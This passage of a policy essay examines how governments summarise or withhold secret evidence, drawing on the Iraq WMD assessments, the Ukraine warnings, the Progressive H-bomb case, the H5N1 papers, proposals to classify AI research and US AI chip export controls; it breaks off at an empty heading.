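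Some of the other rewording was harmless because it removed precision but kept the meaning, as a declassified summary should. The white paper changed the estimate's "about 25,000" centrifuges to "a few tens of thousands", and it said that Iraq's illicit oil income had more than quadrupled but omitted the dollar figures.

### Drones, confidence levels and two added phrases

The white paper also left out a dissent about Iraq's drones. Most agencies thought Iraq was probably developing a drone to deliver biological weapons. The Air Force's intelligence director disagreed, saying the drone's small size strongly suggested it was meant for reconnaissance, although it could in principle carry such weapons. The white paper gave only the majority view, which it attributed to "most analysts". The Senate committee objected that the public therefore didn't know that the agency mainly responsible for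 analysing drone technology disagreed. President Bush cited the drone threat in a televised speech that October.

Officials also added wording that made Iraq sound like a more direct threat to the United States. The estimate listed ways Iraq could deliver anthrax and similar agents, and the white paper added "including potentially against the US Homeland". An aide to the Senate committee told reporters that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and Stu Cohen, who had overseen the estimate, could not say who had added those words. Another addition said that the drones would be especially threatening if they carried chemical or biological agents.

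Elsewhere the editors reworded an admission of ignorance so that it accused Iraq. The estimate says, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." The Carnegie Endowment lists this sentence as omitted, but a version of it survives in the body of the white paper, which says such information "is yet to be uncovered" because of Iraq's "vigorous concealment efforts". The estimate also attributed the gaps to concealment, but the public wording makes it sound as if the missing evidence certainly exists and Iraq has hidden it.

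The estimate's summary of key judgements ended with a box that sorted some of them by confidence. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to assess whether Saddam would attack the United States covertly, or would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda in desperation. The white paper omitted the box. NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite* recounts that senior Democratic senators pressed the CIA to declassify more. The agency then released a few passages in a letter, including a judgement that Iraq for now seemed to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States.

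Publishing the box would have improved the debate, but it would not have corrected the agencies' central mistake, which was to conclude with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### What the Senate committee found

In findings published in July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee treated the estimate and the white paper as separate failures. Kerr (2004) reported in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Even with its caveats, the classified version had not properly explained the uncertainties to policymakers. The white paper also removed caveats, which misrepresented the agencies' judgements to people who could not read the original.

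Committee staff asked why phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" were missing from the white paper. Officials answered that they had expected the paper to represent the whole government, so "we" no longer fitted, and that the change was "purely for stylistic reasons". That may well be true, but the editors could have written "intelligence agencies judge", and a careless deletion misleads readers as much as a deliberate one. After a year of investigation, the staff could not fully explain how the two versions came to differ.

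Most of the changes made Iraq seem more dangerous. The committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that all of them did, but the Carnegie Endowment found several omissions that made the public version less alarming, among them a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The public version did not name any agency that dissented, even though in an earlier study the Carnegie Endowment had found more serious disagreement in this estimate than in any other that the government had declassified.

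The committee had trouble publishing its criticism. When its report came out, the CIA was still reviewing the detailed pages on the white paper, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records. The committee had kept those pages from the agency until then because it feared the CIA would give reporters its own version first.

### The British dossier and the 45 minutes

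Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials that assesses intelligence for ministers, had never written a public document before 2002. That March, Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, read a draft paper on several countries' weapons and asked for more on Iraq. He wrote that the paper had to show why the threat from Iraq was exceptional, and added, "It does not quite do this yet." Advisers then warned him that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent threat, and the government postponed publication. Tony Blair revived the project on September 3 and three weeks later published a dossier on Iraq alone.

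This time the analysts were formally in charge. The JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, was responsible for the text, and Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, told him that the dossier's credibility depended on its being the JIC's work. The most important caveats still disappeared. In March the JIC had called its intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy", and on September 9 it had written that intelligence "remains limited". The dossier said that intelligence could not reveal everything but gave a fuller picture of Iraq's plans, and that the need to protect sources limited the detail it could publish.

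A committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the affair in 2004. It found that the dossier "went to (although not beyond) the outer limits of the intelligence available" (quoted in PBS, 2004). The committee also noted that telling readers that details had been withheld may have led them to imagine "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed. Every declassified summary carries this risk. A reader who trusts the government may treat "we cannot show you the rest" as further evidence, even though the government may have withheld very little.

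The claim about 45 minutes lost its meaning in several steps:

1. The JIC's September 9 assessment reported that Iraqi units could have chemical and biological munitions ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. The intelligence concerned battlefield munitions only.
2. In the dossier's foreword, Blair wrote that Iraq's planning allowed for some "weapons of mass destruction" to be ready within 45 minutes of an order. That phrase also covers nuclear weapons and long-range missiles.
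3. Newspapers assumed the worst. The Sun announced "Brits 45 mins from doom", with reference to British troops in Cyprus, and the defence secretary, who knew that the claim concerned battlefield weapons, did not correct the press.

Blair later told Parliament that he had not known the claim applied only to battlefield weapons when he asked for its vote on the war. The Butler committee concluded that the claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it referred to. The Acronym Institute records that the omission led to suspicions that someone had included the claim for its "eye-catching character". By then Britain's foreign intelligence service, SIS, was also saying that the original report had come into question. The claim was therefore badly sourced as well as badly summarised, but only the summary could have misled people about which weapons it referred to.

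### What Butler and Chilcot found

The Butler committee mostly cleared the government of bad faith. It thought the dossier's statements generally reflected the JIC's past judgements fairly, but it called the failure to convey their limits a serious weakness. The Iraq Inquiry, a longer investigation led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 and was more critical of Blair's foreword. Blair had written that he believed the intelligence "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The intelligence had not established this, and Chilcot thought the JIC should have made that clear, because readers were unlikely to separate the prime minister's belief from the JIC's findings. In a statement quoted by The Independent, he said that Blair and the dossier had presented the judgements "with a certainty that was not justified".

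The two inquiries disagree about the dossier's purpose, though less than they appear to. Butler's committee concluded that the government had not meant it to make the case for a particular course of action, while the Iraq Inquiry concluded that the government had designed it to "make the case" for urgent action to disarm Iraq. But Butler's committee also accepted that ministers wanted to win support for a tougher policy. The JIC was trying to write a neutral assessment that ministers could also use as an argument, which is hard to do in one document.

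Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text, so political pressure on the wording can't be the whole explanation. Specialists in defence intelligence, the experts best placed to object, had questioned how certain the draft sounded, but SIS did not show them a new report that seemed to settle the matter. Two of them put their reservations in writing just before publication, and there is no evidence that other members of the JIC knew. SIS withdrew the new report as unreliable in July 2003.

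Publishing the dossier also seems to have made the secret assessment harder to revise. In December 2002 the JIC used the dossier's judgements to help test Iraq's honesty, and nobody asked the committee to reconsider them before the invasion. UN inspectors told the Security Council on March 7, 2003 that they had found no indication of renewed nuclear activity. Chilcot concluded that the inspectors' reports should have prompted a review. Instead, ministers and officials kept treating Iraq's denials as further proof of deceit.

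### The Ukraine disclosures

In autumn 2021 US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. President Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to warn Moscow in early November, and Avril Haines briefed NATO allies later that month. The public disclosures followed in small pieces over about eleven weeks:

- On December 3, the Washington Post described an unclassified US intelligence document with satellite photographs. Officials said that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops, which could begin early in 2022.
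- On January 14, US officials said that Russia had placed operatives in position to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine and blame it on the Ukrainians.
- On January 22, Britain's Foreign Office said that Moscow was considering a former Ukrainian member of parliament, Yevhen Murayev, as the head of a puppet government. He denied it.
- On February 3, the State Department said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and with actors playing mourners.
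- On February 17, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council what to expect: an invented pretext, emergency meetings in Moscow, then missiles, cyberattacks and an advance on targets that included Kyiv.

The governments released their conclusions, some names and some photographs of troops. They withheld nearly everything that would have shown how they knew what Russian leaders intended, presumably to protect sources and methods. They seldom gave a confidence level or mentioned disagreement between agencies.

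Many people were sceptical. At the briefing on the alleged video, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, and State Department spokesman Ned Price replied that his own statement was the declassified information. Lee was not satisfied and brought up Iraq. He was right to press the point, because declassifying a claim does not provide evidence for it.

French and German officials had more information than reporters did, but they too doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. France's chief of the defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, later told Le Monde that the Americans had been right and that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost to deter Russia. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the war began and had to leave by road. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and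 damaging the economy. They could all see the troops but doubted that Vladimir Putin would use them for something so reckless.

### What confirmed the warnings, and what failed

The claims about troops were easy to check. Maxar, a commercial satellite company, had been publishing images of the build-up since November, and Russians were posting videos of trains loaded with tanks. When Russia announced on February 15 that some units were going home, US officials replied that it was adding thousands of soldiers. New images showed a military bridge over a river in Belarus, a few miles from the Ukrainian border. This evidence independently confirmed what the governments had said about the activity outsiders could see, though it did not reveal Putin's decision. The invasion on February 24 confirmed most of their other claims.

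Public evidence on the other claims is mixed. The staged video never appeared in the form the State Department described. However, Russian-backed separatists did show reporters bodies from a supposed Ukrainian bombing, and the investigative group Bellingcat published experts' findings that one skull had apparently been cut in an autopsy before the supposed bombing. The evidence about Murayev is still thin. Officials sometimes argue that disclosing a plot stopped it, and they may be right, but when a plot doesn't happen, the public can't tell whether the warning worked or was false.

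Other predictions failed. Officials told reporters that the attack might come on February 16, but it did not come that day. In closed briefings early that month, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, told legislators that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion, an estimate that reporters soon published. Kyiv held, and by early April the Russian forces around it had withdrawn. Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong.

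The agencies were right about Russia's plan and badly wrong about how the war would go, but officials expressed both judgements with some assurance. Publishing a confidence level for each could have helped foreign governments decide whether weapons would reach Ukraine in time to matter. The Ukraine disclosures were much more accurate than the Iraq summaries, but it is not clear that they summarised the underlying intelligence any better. If Putin had backed down at the last moment, outsiders would have had little way to judge whether the warnings had been sound.

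### Rules for an honest summary

A declassified summary should keep the confidence level of each main judgement and report dissents, naming the dissenting agency and giving as much of its reasoning as is safe to print. Opponents will exploit the admitted doubts, as officials may object, but the public would be judging the case with information that the decision-makers already had. Reporting that the Energy Department's experts disagreed would have weakened the case about Iraq's aluminium tubes because the evidence for it was weak.

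People who are not promoting the policy should write the summary. Putting an intelligence committee's name on the cover does not ensure this, as the British dossier shows. Butler's review recommended clearer lines between assessment and advocacy. Analysts could draw them by writing the public version alongside the classified one and logging each difference with the reason for it. A security-cleared reviewer from outside the department would then check the log and could object in public to any change that protected no source, including one made for "stylistic reasons". Ministers could still argue for their policy in a separate document under their own names.

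The summary should also make predictions that outsiders can check, and state what would count against them. The satellite photographs did this well for Ukraine. Inspectors could check some of the claims about Iraq, but the governments had never said what they would accept as evidence that they were wrong. An official who restricts an AI model could state that it completes a certain kind of attack in a given share of tests and that rival models rarely do. The company and independent testers could then try to reproduce the result. A prediction that criminals will misuse the model next month is a much worse test, because the restriction may prevent the misuse.

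Finally, when the government publishes the summary, it should set a date for fuller release. The public first saw most of the Iraq estimate's caveats nine months after the white paper, when the war they might have affected had begun. A ministry restricting an AI model could publish confidence levels and dissents on the first day, and promise the rest of its assessment, without the sources, within ninety days or once the company had repaired the flaw. The officials drafting the summary would then know that critics could soon compare it with the original.

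## Dangerous technical detail: the hydrogen bomb article and the H5N1 papers

Publishing the doubts in an intelligence assessment rarely endangers anyone. Some technical evidence is harder to release because, whatever its source, it would also work as instructions. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In 2011 its advisers asked for cuts to two scientific papers on bird flu. Most of the disputed material eventually came out, but both cases helped to separate what the public needs to know from what an attacker needs.

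### The born-secret rule

Information ordinarily becomes classified when an official decides that it should be. The Atomic Energy Act instead defines as "Restricted Data" all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on making nuclear material, and on using it for energy, except what the government has declassified. The government reads this to include a physicist's original ideas about bombs, even if she has had no contact with officials. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Anyone who disclosed it with reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country could go to prison for ten years, and the attorney general could ask a court to block the disclosure in advance.

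Congress had considered a narrower rule, according to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 favoured the free circulation of basic science, which it defined to include "all results capable of accomplishment", but would have let the government restrict the techniques for accomplishing them. After the public learned early in 1946 that Soviet spies had penetrated atomic projects in the United States and Canada, senators put results and techniques into one secret category. The wartime bomb project had already made nearly everything in that category secret, so the change was less drastic than it sounds.

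### The injunction against The Progressive

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who, by his own account, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons (Morland, 2005). In February 1979 he finished an article called "The H-Bomb Secret" for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had worked from encyclopaedias and other published material, interviews, and government-approved tours of weapons plants. The government never claimed that he had stolen documents or seen classified ones. The magazine's editors wanted to show that official secrecy was oppressive and didn't work.

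The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on March 8. Its lawyers argued that even published facts could become secret again when someone combined them into something dangerous. The CIA made a similar argument about its lawyers' bills, but here the government used it to stop a private citizen from publishing.

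Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 and gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). After reading sworn statements from both sides, he concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not publicly available. He relied partly on a sworn statement to that effect from the eminent physicist Hans Bethe. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first test.

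The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren replied that those papers were mostly history, whereas Morland's article was technical, and that Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing atomic data. He added that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

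This comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because Warren weighed how bad each mistake would be but said little about how likely it was. A judge who reasons this way will side with the government whenever it describes a large enough disaster. Warren's better argument was that the public could debate nuclear weapons without knowing how to build a hydrogen bomb. This is surely true of most of the debate, but less true of the magazine's main complaint, that the government was guarding secrets anyone could find, because the technical details were the evidence for that complaint.

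### Two physicists check the secret

Outside groups had suggested that Warren appoint a panel of experts to help him judge the danger. He declined, saying that it would only add more opinions. But he offered to appoint five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have had ten days to seek agreement on particular cuts. The parties did not agree to mediate, so he issued the injunction that afternoon.

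He was probably wrong about the panel. A week later Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California, wrote to Bethe to argue that the secret was already out. *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) contains their ten letters. Kidder listed eight documents and wrote that a Soviet physicist had disclosed a central principle of the bomb in 1976, that magazines had reported it, and that researchers in several countries understood it. Bethe replied that a foreign scientist would have to be "very astute" to put the articles together, and that creative scientists do not usually read much. He also noted that France, despite its excellent physicists, had needed years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb.

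Within a month, Kidder and Bethe had narrowed their disagreement to whether someone abroad would collect and combine the published articles, whose contents they both knew. A court could have used that finding, and a standing panel with clearances could have produced it quickly. The letters also show how secrecy weakens this kind of check. One of Kidder's best exhibits was a 1977 report by his own laboratory's classification officer that German scientists already knew the principle. The report was itself secret, and Bethe had not received it when he wrote his detailed reply. Some of the letters reached the magazine's lawyers, but nobody submitted them to the court. Kidder believes that Bethe conceded the point in his last letter, a cryptic handwritten note.

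### How the secret got out

The government fought much of its case against The Progressive in sealed papers. It also persuaded the court to hear its most important testimony without the defendants present, according to *Beyond the H-bomb case*, by DeVolpi, Marsh, Postol and colleagues, physicists who helped the magazine. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs that anyone could consult in the library of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials reclassified the reports and closed the library, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works. When The Progressive asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, he refused in a classified opinion that the magazine could not read. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter,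 but seven newspapers printed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

The lawsuit also gave foreign governments official confirmation that they could not have got from the article alone. The department's own rules forbade its weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of such writing. Yet Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, stated in a public affidavit that Morland, a freelance writer, had correctly described the basic principles of the weapon. The House Committee on Government Operations listed this among the unanswered questions of the case.

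By 2015 the department was handling these disputes more quietly. It asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to his history of the hydrogen bomb but did not try to force him or block the book. A New York Times story about the disagreement still turned the book into something of a bestseller, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015).

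The 1979 injunction lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of weapons, that disclosed much of what the government was trying to suppress. This made the order against the magazine pointless, so the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979), and The Progressive published the article in November. A settlement a year later released about 95% of the sealed papers and left the magazine with legal costs of about $250,000. No higher court ruled on the born-secret rule. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though such help would be hard to detect.

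### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed a large share of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported altering the virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Researchers use ferrets because flu behaves in them much as it does in humans. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Governments needed to know about the finding because it suggested that a pandemic could start naturally.

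The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for the work, and the government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board consists of outside experts who give advice but cannot stop publication. In December 2011 it recommended that Science and Nature publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It hoped this would warn the world without helping anyone make a weapon.

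The plan also required getting the missing details to the scientists who track flu outbreaks and prepare vaccines, many of whom worked in countries where the virus was circulating. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and how to stop recipients from passing the details on. They never found a workable system. When the World Health Organization gathered experts in February 2012, the group leaned strongly towards sharing the research openly. "It was not unanimous, but a very strong consensus," Anthony Fauci, who represented the United States, told the New York Times, as quoted by the blog emptywheel.

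The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority gave three main reasons.

- The revised papers did not seem to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so they gave no immediate help to an attacker.
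- New information from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could improve the monitoring of wild viruses.
- Countries share flu data because they expect others to do the same, and American censorship could damage that cooperation.

The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did give immediate help. In their reading, some of his altered viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. Looking for the laboratory mutations could distract people from more important ones. Experts who had read the same paper and could question its author disagreed about whether it amounted to a recipe, so an official should be wary of claiming that the answer is obvious.

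Part of the case for openness was secret. The board had received unpublished data on the spread of the virus, and its agenda included a classified security briefing. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* noted that the board did not elaborate on its new evidence. Fouchier had said publicly in February, though, that his virus was less contagious and less deadly than early press reports claimed, according to MDedge, a medical news site. The board also published the vote and a full account of the minority's reasons, much more than readers of the 2002 white paper on Iraq received.

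Separately, the Dutch government told Fouchier that under European export rules he needed a licence to send his manuscript to a journal abroad. He objected that this was censorship of science but applied anyway, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. Science published the paper in June, a month after Nature had published Kawaoka's.

Erasmus Medical Center continued to contest the requirement in court. The export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but a Dutch district court ruled in 2013 that neither exemption covered Fouchier's work. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. As with Morland's article, Fouchier's work was published without the courts settling the main question.

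### Separating the finding from the method

McMahon's abandoned distinction fits both disputes better than the rule that replaced it. In the H5N1 papers, the finding was that the virus can adapt to spread between mammals, and the method was the steps that produced the altered virus. Voters and legislators usually need only the finding to judge a policy, while an attacker who already suspects that something is possible needs the method. So a government can often publish the finding and withhold the method, and officials who say they can publish neither should have to explain why.

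In practice, it is harder to separate the finding from the method. Outsiders may be unable to test a finding without the method, so somebody independent has to see both. Defenders may need the method too, as the flu monitors did. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff 2019) also sets out eight degrees of disclosure for AI research, from an idea through a detailed paper and a trained model to a finished product. Each step leaves less work for someone who wants to misuse the research. A government may therefore withhold too little if it holds back only the trained model, or far too much if it holds back the idea.

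Sometimes the finding itself is dangerous. Around 1940, physicists in America measured how well graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, found that it would work very well, and kept the result secret. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. An Oak Ridge history quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently had its scientists seen the American figures. The figures would have been enough to show them that a graphite reactor was worth trying, even without instructions for building one.

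Withholding research can also reveal a finding. In April 1940, American scientists agreed to stop publishing work that might help Germany build a bomb, and this secrecy kept a useful number from the Germans. But early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading nuclear researchers no longer appeared in foreign journals. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a uranium bomb immediately.

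A finding is most dangerous when capable people have overlooked or abandoned a route and could follow it quickly once they knew it worked. By 1979 everyone knew that hydrogen bombs were possible, so only the design would have helped a weapons programme. A jailbreak may be closer to the graphite case, since a skilled user who learns which style of trick works might reproduce it in an afternoon. Attackers learn little from the failure rate about where to start, so an official can publish it at once and wait to name the trick until the company has fixed the weakness.

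### Classifying AI research on the nuclear model

Some researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI want governments to be able to keep dangerous advances secret. Mark and Scher examine how a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act might work. Agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, including work done outside government, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. They call this a sound policy but don't say it should take priority over others. Much of the practical design is still missing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still lists as open questions how companies could protect their algorithmic secrets and how governments could help.

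The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order against publishing such research would be a prior restraint, like the one in Morland's case, and courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. A paper describing a more efficient way to train models would rarely meet that standard, because the harm would depend on what other people later built with it.

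The Progressive case gives the government little support. Judge Warren accepted the government's argument, but his trial court ruling does not bind other courts, and the case ended before a higher court could review it. Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Better evidence of harm would strengthen the government's position, but the government would still have to connect that harm to the particular paper it wanted to suppress.

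They think a licensing system for releasing models would survive a legal challenge more easily if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a rule that the government must justify each refusal. They also expect courts to give model weights less protection than the algorithms that people write and discuss. This seems right and suggests that a government worried about a dangerous model should restrict the model before it restricts the research.

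The nuclear comparison has practical problems too. When Congress wrote the born-secret rule, the government already controlled nearly all the knowledge the rule covered. AI research developed in public, in universities and companies around the world, and a law covering "all data concerning the design of AI models" would apply to textbooks. Under a born-secret rule, officials would also not have to explain why a particular piece of information is dangerous, and that explanation is what outsiders most need to be able to challenge.

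Enforcement would also be harder. The Energy Department could not read every citizen's work before publication, and Representative Paul McCloskey told the House Committee on Government Operations that this made the 1954 law "illusory". He asked whether the threat of the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself, and a department lawyer replied that this "may very well be true". Such a threat would mostly deter careful researchers with jobs to lose and do little to stop anonymous ones abroad. The Argonne physicists said that officials who can choose what to classify and declassify can also shape the public debate.

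A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It could let an agency ask a court to delay publication of one specific method for a fixed period, after reviewers with security clearances and the right technical skills had compared it with what was already public. The agency would publish the finding and its reasons for withholding the rest, unless the reviewers agreed that the finding itself was dangerous. The rule could still fail, as the 1979 injunction did, if a second researcher published the same idea the next week.

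Kidder made a more basic objection in his first letter to Bethe. He argued that the only real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was access to the fissile material that fuels them, and that faith in secrecy distracted governments from controlling it. Mark and Scher themselves compare AI chips to fissile material. If the comparison holds, it supports controlling chips more than classifying research, since a government can restrict chip sales without stopping anyone from publishing.

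## Export controls on AI chips since 2022

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, saying they could help the Chinese military. Chips are easier to control than ideas because a few companies design the best ones and every chip has to be delivered to its buyer. Officials have since tightened, loosened and again tightened the restrictions, and US law let them make nearly all of these decisions without first showing the public their evidence.

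### What the law lets officials skip

A US agency must normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer the important ones. People the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of civilian goods with military uses, exempts most decisions under it from both the comment process and this kind of court review. The usual procedures still apply mainly to penalties. A challenger can still argue that a control is unconstitutional, as Daniel Bernstein did over encryption, or that officials exceeded their powers. But the Commerce Department can answer with classified evidence that only the judge sees, under a rule described in Visual Compliance's *information sharing for purposes of judicial review* (2020).

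An earlier export law contained the same exemption, but it also stated Congress's intent that officials publish draft export rules for comment "to the extent practicable", according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The 2018 Act's section on procedure has no such statement. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies work, called the exemption unnecessary and recommended repealing it. Its view seems right, since ordinary administrative law already has exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs.

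The Act requires the president to tell one House committee and one Senate committee about proposed changes to the export regulations in advance and to explain the reasons to them, but it does not require a public explanation.

A second provision, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, requires the department to keep licence applications, licences and its decisions on them from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest. Officials used similar wording in an older law to refuse a request for the names of licence holders. According to the court record on Justia, a legal database, they said that they had promised applicants confidentiality and that the names could help competitors. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee in Congress can demand the records, but the committee may publish confidential ones only if its full membership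 decides that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest".

Technology can also be exported without leaving the country. If a chip designer in California shows controlled technical plans or source code to an employee who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule makes sense for secrets people can carry in their heads, but it means a control on technology can immediately affect a company's own staff. In June 2026 the US government used its export powers on two AI models.

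### Letters to one company

The Commerce Department uses an is-informed letter to impose a licence requirement on one named company without publishing a rule.

1. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that runs export controls, decides that sales of a product carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in a prohibited use, such as equipping a foreign army.
2. It informs the company, which from that moment needs a licence for the sales the letter describes.
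3. The company applies for licences or stops selling. Its competitors may have received the same letter, a different one or none.

Lowenstein Sandler (2022), a law firm, told its clients that BIS rarely used these letters. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, received one on August 26, 2022. It immediately needed a licence to sell its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the company's filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reported that about $400 million of Nvidia's quarterly sales was at stake. Within days, officials allowed Nvidia to continue the work abroad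 needed to finish developing the H100.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China. The government's reason, which Nvidia (2025) reported in a single sentence, was that the chips might be used in a supercomputer in China or diverted to one. Five days later, officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed, according to its results for that quarter.

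The public learned of both requirements because Nvidia is publicly traded and must tell investors about large losses, which is a weak basis for public accountability. A private start-up that received the same letter might have said nothing, and the restriction would then have been a deep secret in Pozen's sense.

Six weeks after the 2022 letter, BIS published a general rule with similar limits, so the letter served as a stopgap. Officials began to relax the requirement in the 2025 letter after three months and never turned it into a published rule.

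### What the published rules explained

The rule of October 7, 2022 applied to every company. BIS argued that advanced chips and the supercomputers built from them could help China design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded both a transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and a processing score of 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 5,000. The H100 scores nearly 16,000.

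After the 2022 rules, Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. This was legal, and anyone who read the rules could see why. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link-speed test and added one based on processing power per unit of chip area. It said both sets of rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370 on the rules' measure of total processing power. A chip of its density needed a licence if it scored 2,400 or more.

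Officials can fairly argue from this history that companies can use any published threshold to design chips that fall just below it. The H20 also had very fast memory, which helps run large models and which the published thresholds did not cover. The government could still have explained in April 2025 why memory speed now worried it. Nvidia already knew which features the letter covered, so an explanation would have revealed little.

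The much more ambitious AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into groups. It placed few limits on exports to close allies, barred nearly all exports to countries under US arms embargoes, and capped computing power for most of the rest. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. BIS argued that Chinese companies could otherwise obtain or use chips through third countries.

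All three rules rested mainly on public information: chip specifications, China's declared ambition to lead the world in AI, its policy of sharing civilian technology with its military, and general accounts of what AI can do in war. Officials gave little detail about which Chinese military projects depended on American chips, or how heavily. As in the encryption debate, public evidence could support a general policy without showing how much damage one shipment would do.

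### What outsiders could check

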